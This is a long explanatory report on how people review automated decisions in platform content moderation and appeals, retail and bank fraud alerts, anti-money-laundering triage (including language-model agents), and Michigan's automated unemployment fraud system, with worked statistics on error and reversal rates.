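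Language models have taken over part of the first review. In January 2025 Meta announced that it had started using them to provide a second opinion on some posts before it acted. That May, it reported that they were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it was removing posts from the review queue when the models classified them with high confidence as not breaking its rules. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* mentions a pilot with language models, and by March 2026 Meta was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. PwC, which advises companies on such changes, expects "evaluator agents" to take over more and more front-line work and leave people with disputed, novel and high-risk cases. In one arrangement it describes, the AI runs on its own and specialists review its performance once a month. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the decisions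 that nobody checks would still count as fully automated.

Clearing the queue in this way saves moderators much routine work but also changes what their statistics mean. Suppose 30 of 100 flags are wrong and a moderator catches all of them, for an agreement rate of 70%. If a language model first clears 25 of the wrong flags, 75 flags remain, of which five are wrong. The same moderator, working just as carefully, now agrees with 93% of flags. Wrong flags are also rarer, which may make them easier to miss. If the model wrongly clears a threat, no moderator will see it unless something else, such as a user's report, sends it back.

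Platforms have also used human decisions to measure how well moderation works. When Meta improved reviewer training and workflows in late 2025, its estimate of how common nudity and sexual activity were on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to the change in how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta now uses AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models flag posts, review the flags and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, and Meta would need people to find those mistakes by judging posts without seeing the models' output.

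## Appeals against removed posts and suspended accounts

An appeal lets a user tell the platform something the first reviewer of their post didn't know, such as why a father had photographed his son's infection. This only helps if someone who can restore the post considers it. In the EU, a user can complain to the platform and then turn to an outside dispute body or a court, and the people who decide at each stage see different evidence.

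### From the notice to the court

How well a user can argue an appeal depends on how specific the platform's notice is. Someone who knows which post supposedly broke which rule can explain that it was satire or news reporting. Many people whose Instagram accounts Meta suspended in 2025 didn't have this information. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan whom Meta accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation without telling her which post it meant. She could only guess that software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops.

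The platform decides the complaint itself, but Article 20(6) bars it from leaving the decision entirely to software. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression wants people involved in such appeals as a check on automated systems. The second reviewer can see the post and the rule but might not hear from the person who posted it. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) includes a chance to give written reasons among its principles for fair appeals, which suggests that users can't count on getting that chance.

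Some appeals are closed without human review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) summarises a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of a woman on Instagram as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta reassessed and removed the image only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. According to KPMG's comparison of platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially those on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse.

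A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. One of these, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six platforms free of charge. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre asks the platform for the disputed post or, for a suspended account, the last item that led to the suspension. Its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own rules. They don't assess how the platform reached its decision, so they would uphold the removal of a post that broke the rules even if the moderator hadn't read it.

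The centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, and the platform doesn't have to follow it. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

A court's judgment binds the platform, and a user can sue at any stage. Judges can demand evidence of how the platform decided, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. But a lawsuit is slower and more expensive, as the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) notes.

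Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which can question Meta about its internal processes. The Board's ruling on a post binds the company, but the Board takes few cases and, under its current rules, can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

### Reversal rates from 10% to 94%

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported under the Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decision in 39% of them.

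| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 510,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 430,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,000 | 11.8% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

This table can't be used to rank the platforms' first decisions, with YouTube at the top and SHEIN at the bottom. To see why, suppose three platforms each remove 10,000 posts and receive 1,000 complaints, and none of them ever restores a post that broke its rules.

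| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Complaints about wrong removals | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Posts restored | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong removals never corrected | 4,600 | 100 | 450 |

Platform A makes poor first decisions, and the users who appeal are typical of everyone whose posts it removes. Platform B makes a tenth as many mistakes, but everyone whose post it wrongly removes appeals, and its appeal reviewers are careful, so it has the same reversal rate as A. Platform C makes the same mistakes as B and receives the same appeals, but its reviewers uphold nearly every removal. It therefore has by far the lowest reversal rate, yet it leaves more than four times as many mistakes uncorrected as B. Telling the three apart would require rechecking a random sample of the removals nobody appealed and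 of the appeals each platform rejected.

YouTube's 9.6% could therefore reflect good first decisions, appeal reviewers who are reluctant to reverse them, or many hopeless complaints. The last explanation has some support, since YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all very large platforms. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so a platform with careless appeal reviewers could report similar numbers.

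Platforms also classify appeals differently. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals about earlier reports on Tumblr, which the company owns. Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. It could therefore report a rejection rate of about 1% if it counted all appeals, or 100% if it counted only those it considered valid.

Maynard's figures don't separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones. TikTok's reports come closest to allowing a comparison. TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok claims 97.6% accuracy for these decisions, which is consistent with a reversal rate of 46% because only some people complain, and those with a good case are probably more likely to do so.

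The absolute numbers are harder to reconcile. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in that half-year. The same accuracy would imply about 2.3 million wrong automated removals in the next half-year, roughly a third as many. Complaints also cover human decisions, suspended accounts, milder restrictions and refusals to act on a report, which may explain the difference. If they don't, TikTok's checks are missing many mistakes that its appeal reviewers find.

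### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Very few people take a rejected complaint beyond the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the half-year, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms rejected. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. He suggests that only strong cases may get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions, but says it isn't possible to tell from the data.

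The Appeals Centre's figures point to a duller explanation. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. (If the complaint is about a post that is still online, staff can follow the link instead.) These are its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, by default | 7,378 | 72% |
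| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which staff saw the content. The 88% can't be used to judge moderation because it includes default decisions, which penalize a platform for sending nothing and don't show that it was wrong. The European Commission reports that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, but doesn't explain how it counted defaults.

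The 59% depends on who complains. When staff saw the content, they overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, mostly about hate speech, and won 68% of them. The Slovak group digiQ won 84%. Such groups know the rules and can choose their cases. The centre says platforms may never have assessed some of the Slovak posts, so these cases don't measure how well moderators judge what they see.

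Suspended accounts produced most of the defaults. By the end of March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but had seen the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases, a much lower rate than for posts. However, those cases are only about 3% of the disputes and are a poor basis for judging the rest, especially if platforms supplied content more readily when they had a strong case.

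Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile bio. In 2025 YouTube argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data (Black Belt News Network, 2025). YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts for review.

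Defaults have nonetheless become more common. They made up about half of all decisions in the centre's first report, which covered the period to August 2025, judging by proportions reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts only in June 2025, which probably explains much of the increase.

Winning a dispute doesn't necessarily get an account back or a post taken down. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

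### One cartoon in a matching database

Appeals can also reveal that many wrong removals have the same cause. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, of three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022 because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a database of images that reviewers have already classified. Meta stores each image as a string of data called a hash, and its software can check both new uploads and old posts for matches.

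According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered such a bank, so presumably a second person made the same mistake. It is unclear whether that person knew what the first had decided. If they did, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the image belonged in the bank.

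After that, Meta's software could remove the cartoon wherever it found a match, without further human review. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (97.7%). Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke no rule, so all 215 removals were wrong, and the appeals became an unplanned test of whether reviewers catch errors. The success rate shows that the reviewers weren't simply approving the software's decisions. But they were all judging the same image, so this is closer to one test than to 215.

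The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. Meta upheld the removal on appeal but cited its rule against inciting violence instead, and later admitted that this was wrong too.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed this user's post, but a month later Meta still hadn't reviewed the image. Meta restored the remaining posts, including those by users who had never appealed, only after the Board chose the case. Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but did not let it publish the number. The total would be about 2,150 if one user in ten appealed, or 21,500 if only one in a hundred did.

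The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals should trigger a review of the image in the bank. Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022, updated 2023) that it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it again. Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank so that software does not act on it in future.

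Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that a later step in the process may correct an earlier error. This is a reasonable objection to judging the whole system by one component, but in this case the later step corrected 210 removals while the bank kept causing new ones.

### The mass suspensions of 2025 and 2026

Tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had wrongly suspended their Facebook or Instagram accounts, according to the BBC, which heard from more than 500 of them. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider problem. Pinterest had faced similar complaints earlier that year and blamed an "internal error", according to TechBriefly's *Instagram users report surge in unjust account bans* (2025).

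Complaints rose sharply again in March 2026, when PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that over 61,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to fix its AI moderation. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many suspensions were wrong, because anyone can sign and some suspended users will have broken the rules.

Meta promised to look at the account of anyone who appealed. Users claimed AI was deciding appeals as well as suspensions, and that they could reach a person only by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support. Meta did not comment on these claims to the BBC. It often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them, which suggests some suspensions were wrong, although Meta may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

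In at least one case, a person seems to have reviewed the account. In May 2025, Meta suspended a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta suspended him again, this time on Facebook too.

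If the apology was justified, the moderator had confirmed a mistake. In that case, the second suspension suggests that Meta restored the account without removing whatever triggered the first one. That would resemble what happened with the cartoon, but this is a guess because Meta hasn't explained either suspension.

In 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account closure, and upheld Meta's decision. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed those two posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew there.

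The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Some said Meta refused their appeals within moments. A refusal that fast would leave a human reviewer no time to read an account's posts, though the Board calls this evidence anecdotal. The Board argued that an appeal isn't effective if a platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It wants platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can cost someone the account. The stakes are higher on Instagram because Meta has no temporary suspension there, only a ban on live broadcasts and then permanent closure. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these points as principles for the industry, without formal recommendations to Meta.

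The journalist got Meta's attention through her contacts, and some of the BBC's interviewees did so through the press. Most users have no such contacts or press coverage and depend on the ordinary appeal. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta can still contest the finding. People whom Meta accuses of child sexual exploitation probably can't turn to the Appeals Centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material.

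## Fraud alerts at shops, payment firms and banks

Platforms rarely ask an author for an explanation before removing a post, but fraud analysts can often ask a customer for one before deciding, because the goods are still in the warehouse or the money is still in the account. How long they have to ask and who pays for a mistake depend on whether the alert concerns a shop's order, a transfer or possible money laundering.

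### An order, a transfer and an account

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the review step at a large online retailer. A model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved orders below 500 and rejected those above 617. Analysts reviewed the remaining orders, about 15% of the total, using the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the customer's IP address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. They could approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer.

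A shop's analyst usually has no legal deadline, but the customer is waiting, and managers may want faster decisions at busy times such as Black Friday. The shop bears most of the cost whether the analyst approves a fraudulent order or declines an honest one.

An analyst who holds a transfer at a payment firm typically knows how the sender usually pays, but may know little about the recipient or the reason for the payment. The analyst can release or refuse the transfer, sometimes within minutes. In Brazil, as the PixSim simulation assumed, a suspicious transfer goes through if nobody decides within 30 or 60 minutes. British law has allowed firms since October 2024 to delay a payment by up to four business days if they reasonably suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or someone else.

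If the analyst wrongly releases a transfer, the customer may lose the money for good. In Britain, the sending and receiving payment firms must split the cost of reimbursing most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Wrongly holding a transfer could make an honest customer miss a rent payment or lose a house purchase.

A money-laundering investigator at a bank looks for patterns across weeks or months of transactions and compares them with what the bank knows about the customer's business. The investigator can close the alert or open a case, which may lead the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank may also watch the account more closely, restrict it or close it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* lists following up with the customer as one of the steps before a report. US banks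 generally have 30 days to file after they detect facts that warrant a report, or 60 if they have no suspect.

Errors in this work mostly harm people outside the bank. Missed laundering helps criminals keep their profits, and the bank is penalized only if a regulator finds out. An unjustified suspicion can lead a bank to freeze an honest customer's account, as FICO's *How to Reduce AML False Positives and False Negatives* notes. US banks are not allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, so customers can't contest it.

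### A fifth of orders, by the merchants' own account

Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. They reported that merchants screened 21% of orders by hand on average, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of those.

The Merchant Risk Council, an association for payment and fraud professionals, ran the survey with two Visa businesses that sell fraud and dispute tools. A market research firm collected the answers in November and December 2025. The sponsors have a commercial interest in a move from manual to automated screening, one of the trends they report. The figures are merchants' own estimates, and nobody checked them against order records.

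Part of the fall from 25% to 21% may also be due to a change in the sample, which included more merchants from Europe and Latin America in 2026 than before. The report's summary describes the 21% as a share of orders, while the main text describes it as the share of merchants who screen by hand. The summary's description is more plausible, because the report compares the figure with the share of orders screened digitally.

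Many of the orders behind the 82% acceptance rate probably come from a middle band where the model makes no recommendation, so the rate doesn't measure how often analysts overrode the model. At the retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, about 85% of the orders in that band were honest, so even a perfect analyst would have accepted most of them. To find out whether analysts accept the right orders, researchers need to know which ones were fraudulent.

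### The same three analysts, twice

Two experiments measured this with real orders from that retailer and the same three professional analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts judged past orders from the middle band in three stages. They saw only the order data at first, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score too.

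Each explanation listed the six facts that had most affected the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of producing such lists. Analysts judged 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 with each kind of explanation. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, though their results do little to promote it.

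| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
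| Data, score and random explanation | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In 2021 the score made the analysts a quarter faster but much less accurate. Half the orders in the sample were fraudulent, so their 51% accuracy was about what guessing would achieve. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about 8% of the time, which meets the 10% significance threshold the researchers had set but not the more usual 5%. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but that could easily be due to chance.

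The analysts also agreed with one another less often when they saw the score (63% of the time, down from 77%). If all three had simply copied it, they would probably have agreed more, so automation bias may not be the explanation. Jesus and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence either way because few orders went to all three analysts.

Amarasinghe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai suspected that the artificial sample had distorted the result. Analysts who expect about 15% of orders to be fraudulent will miss a lot of fraud when the true share is 50%. The team repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 orders in each condition, and let analysts escalate doubtful orders as they would at work. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random facts from the model's data and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits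 of the IP address.

This time the score improved analysts' accuracy by almost six percentage points, because they declined 12% of legitimate orders, down from 19%. They declined about 49% of fraudulent orders with or without the score, so they missed roughly half the fraud in the middle band.

The score also saved 28 seconds per order, mostly because analysts escalated fewer orders for a deeper check, which could include a call to the customer. They escalated 2.2% of orders when they saw the score and 5.9% when they didn't. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalation, so the lower rate accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

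Accuracy is a poor measure here. Someone who approved every order unread would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. The researchers therefore preferred a measure of lost revenue, which they call *percent dollar regret*. With the values they chose after looking at the retailer's data and consulting the analysts, it comes to:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{3F+0.8B}{4H}$$

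*F* is the value of the fraudulent orders that analysts approved, *B* the value of the honest orders they declined, and *H* the value of all honest orders. Missed fraud counts three times its value because it costs the shop the goods and fees and may attract more fraud. A declined honest order counts 0.8 times its value because the customer might complete the purchase with another card. Each honest order counts four times its value because the customer is likely to come back.

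Regret was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. If fraudulent and honest orders are of similar size, approving everything would give a regret of about 13% and declining everything 20%. On these assumptions, the analysts did better than either blanket policy, but the score did little to make their decisions more profitable.

None of the explanations improved on the score alone, and analysts did about as well with the random facts as with the real explanations. The real explanations slowed analysts down by 6 to 16 seconds per order but made them more confident, raising the share of decisions they were sure of from 24% with the score alone to between 27% and 36%. Bank staff might therefore say that explanations help even when they don't reduce mistakes.

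The 2022 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the analysts' real work, but three people at one shop can't represent the whole profession. The analysts always worked without the score before working with it, so some of the later improvement may come from practice. Neither experiment deliberately included wrong scores, so neither can show how often analysts notice when a score is badly wrong.

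### Whether a review adds anything to the score

Companies that sell fraud models often argue that manual review only repeats the model's work. Ryan (2021) makes this case in *The Pros and Cons of Manual Fraud Reviews*, published on the website of Experian, which sells fraud analytics. He imagines an applicant with a new address where several people with different surnames have recently been registered. He argues that a reviewer would at best notice this and flag the application, as the model already has, and at worst miss it.

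The 2022 experiment gives this argument some support. Since the score barely changed how much money was lost, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts pick up the same signals. A better test would compare the analysts with the model's best cut-off within the middle band. If the cut-off lost less money than the analysts did, the shop could replace routine review with a single threshold.

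Zanuldin (2022), in *Fraud Myth Busters Part 3*, goes further and calls for fully automated decisions. He argues that reviewers are biased and inconsistent, and that a fraud team can't handle a sudden 35% rise in sales. He is right that capacity is a problem, but he offers no figures to show that automated decisions are more accurate.

The best reply to both is that an analyst can obtain facts the model never had. For example, the real cardholder can say whether she ordered the laptop. Ryan accepts this, since he recommends manual review where the reviewer can bring new information. His argument is much weaker against analysts who make enquiries than against those who only reread the model's data. Enquiries also leave evidence that someone considered the case, which Uber lacked for three of the four drivers.

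Nobody seems to have measured how often such enquiries lead to the right decision. The retailer's analysts told the researchers that escalated orders very likely end in a correct decision, and the experiment counted all of them as correct. A call should work well against a stolen card if the analyst has the real owner's number. It will work less well when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer may insist that nothing is wrong.

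Contacting customers also takes time, and some won't wait. Ryan reports a poll of about 150 practitioners, half of whom said that more than 50% of applicants flagged for identity discrepancies gave up. He counts these applicants as potentially good customers lost to delay, but some were presumably fraudsters deterred by the questions.

### Where the 95% comes from

Articles about money laundering often claim that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. Sayari, which sells screening tools, repeats the range in its *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026), and Retail Banker International gives 95% as an estimate. Furst's guest post on another vendor's blog, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes the range to a report by the consultancy PwC, but it is unclear how PwC arrived at it.

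The closest thing to underlying data is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for US banks. Participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report. But one report can cover several alerts, and some reports start with a tip from staff or the police, so the true share could be lower or higher.

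The institute has a stake in this number, because it argues that the rules make banks do a lot of work that is of little use to the police. It reports that a median of only 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

A more basic problem with calling the other 96% false is that the bank may have been wrong not to report some of those alerts. If investigators closed every alert unread, the bank would record a false positive rate of 100%, however accurate the software was. The 90% to 95% range therefore fairly describes how much work produces no report, but it is weak evidence of how many alerts were wrong.

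Datos Insights' *Are You Too Negative About False Positives?* calls false positives a necessary by-product of automated monitoring. That seems reasonable for a system meant to find rare crimes, as long as someone reviews its alerts.

### Dismissing every alert

With money-laundering alerts, ratification may be a smaller danger than a bank dismissing alerts without assessing them. Innocent people lose accounts or payments when reviewers ratify false positives, but when a bank dismisses alerts in bulk, it also discards correct ones and the laundering continues.

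The usual measures can make mass dismissal look like excellent work. Suppose 40 of 1,000 alerts are genuine. An investigator who confirms all 1,000 unread is right about 40, while one who dismisses them all unread is right about 960 but misses every genuine alert.

| | Confirms everything | Dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 0% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 100% |
| Override precision | No overrides | 96% |
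| Genuine alerts passed on | 40 | 0 |

The investigator who dismisses every alert corrects all of the machine's wrong flags and is right in 96% of overrides, so an auditor looking only for rubber-stamping would find nothing wrong. To detect the failure, the auditor has to add genuine cases to the queue and count how many the investigator dismisses, or have someone else investigate a sample of closed alerts.

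Recent enforcement cases show banks losing genuine alerts before an investigator can judge them. In an order made public in May 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, faulted a savings institution that had expanded quickly into payment processing. According to National Law Review's *The OCC's Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks*, the institution used an automated system to triage its alerts and closed "a very high percentage" of them, including some it should have escalated. The OCC also found the institution's internal audits weak and ordered it to search past activity for suspicious transactions it had failed to report.

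Bank of America's failures were far larger, and in October 2026 US authorities imposed penalties of about $1.2 billion on it. The OCC found that the bank had filed no report on 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). The bank had too few investigators for its open cases, and its automated systems failed to open cases for some activity that warranted them. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* reports that suspicious activity went uninvestigated for long periods, so the bank's reports on it were late and of limited use to the police.

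Bank of America seems to have set its monitoring thresholds to match its staffing. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank described a 2021 adjustment of its monitoring system as "case load reduction" and treated some loss of suspicious activity reports as "permissible". When it eventually lowered its thresholds, it expected investigations to double and projected that it would need about 750 more staff. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*, citing the Treasury's enforcement order, puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. That is roughly one investigation per additional employee per working day.

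These findings show that a bank with competent investigators can still miss a great deal, because its software closes or never raises alerts the investigators should see. The findings don't cover how carefully the banks' investigators judged the alerts they opened.

Closing an alert also takes much less work than reporting it. A suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours on average, according to a Bank Policy Institute survey cited by Consumer Finance Monitor. That figure may be high, because the institute was arguing that the government had underestimated the burden. Even so, an investigator with a long queue has an obvious reason to decide that an alert is harmless.

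Banks also have reasons to report too much. Greg Baer told the US Senate's banking committee, on behalf of a banking association, that examiners grade large banks on measurable quantities such as the number of alerts and reports (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). US institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes many past reports as based largely on thresholds or on unusual but lawful behaviour, often without a full analysis. Filing a report this way comes close to ratifying the alert, and a bank could do it with some alerts while dismissing others unread.

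### Language models that triage alerts

Software companies now offer language-model agents that gather the evidence on an alert, recommend closing or escalating it, and draft a rationale. If such an agent closes alerts itself, its mistakes are hard to detect, as an investigator's are, because nobody looks at a closed alert again. There is very little independent evidence on how well these agents perform in banks.

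*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports the most relevant test. Its system must base each recommendation on retrieved evidence and cite it, and then checks whether the recommendation changes as it should when key facts change. For decisions to escalate, the system had an F1 score of 0.62, which combines the share of genuine cases it found with the share of its escalations that were justified. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss 38% of the cases it should escalate, and 38% of its escalations would be unnecessary.

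Its written reasons scored much better than its decisions, with 98% of the citations valid and 88% of the claims supported by the evidence. Well-referenced reasons might easily lead a reviewer to trust the recommendation too much, just as the retailer's analysts became more confident with explanations that didn't help them.

*AMLBench* (2026) tests a later stage of an investigation, in which agents trace funds through 24 real blockchain incidents. The largest, the Bybit case, involves about 2.6 million transfer records. The benchmark measures how many relevant transfers an agent finds and how many of those it includes in its final answer. Because the agent starts from a known incident, the results can't show whether the agent would have closed the original alert by mistake.

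*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports a related experiment that compared seven models with 1,201 people as investment advisers. The people endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, and the models never did. But the models endorsed only 44% of the safe investments, such as an index fund, while the people endorsed 78%. Similar caution in fraud alerts could put many honest customers under suspicion. The human advisers were laypeople, so the result doesn't show that models outperform professional analysts.

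Firms are adopting AI before better evidence is available. In Visa's survey, 53% of merchants said they used generative AI to manage fraud, though this could mean anything from drafting emails to deciding orders. An expert quoted in Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* predicts that AI agents will lead banks to file more suspicious activity reports, but "not necessarily better" ones. The savings institution's triage system shows that automation can also close too many alerts. Before a bank lets an agent close alerts, it could have investigators examine a random sample of those the agent would close, without seeing its recommendation or reasons.

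## Fraud flags in public benefits and tax

Much of the evidence on banks' alerts comes from companies with a commercial interest or from short summaries of regulators' findings. Public agencies leave a fuller record because state auditors can demand their files, courts can make them justify individual decisions, members of parliament can question the officials in charge, and campaigners can file freedom of information requests. But this record is skewed towards failures, because inquiries tend to follow scandals and agencies whose reviewers do their job well attract little attention.

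In public benefits and tax, people who have very little can lose money because of a wrong fraud flag. The agency that raises the flag usually also decides whether they owe it money.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people had to pay fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

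One cause was that the agency estimated weekly wages crudely, by spreading a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman is out of work for six weeks and truthfully reports no wages, then works the other seven weeks at $700 a week. Her $4,900 averages $377 a week over the quarter, so she seems to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed.

Many of the accused had little chance to explain this. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency failed to give people proper notice of the accusation, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld. Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, but that overstates the evidence, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Judges also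 sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that didn't involve fraud, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports.

The state then reviewed more than 20,000 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. This review didn't depend on who had appealed, so the earlier figure of 92% was apparently close to the true error rate.

### Comparing 93% with 47.5%

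Staff had been involved in about 28,000 other fraud findings from the same period. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This does not necessarily mean that adding a person halved the error rate.

The two figures can't show that. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so staff may have received different kinds of cases. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so the figures would omit any case in which an employee looked at a flag and rightly cleared the claimant.

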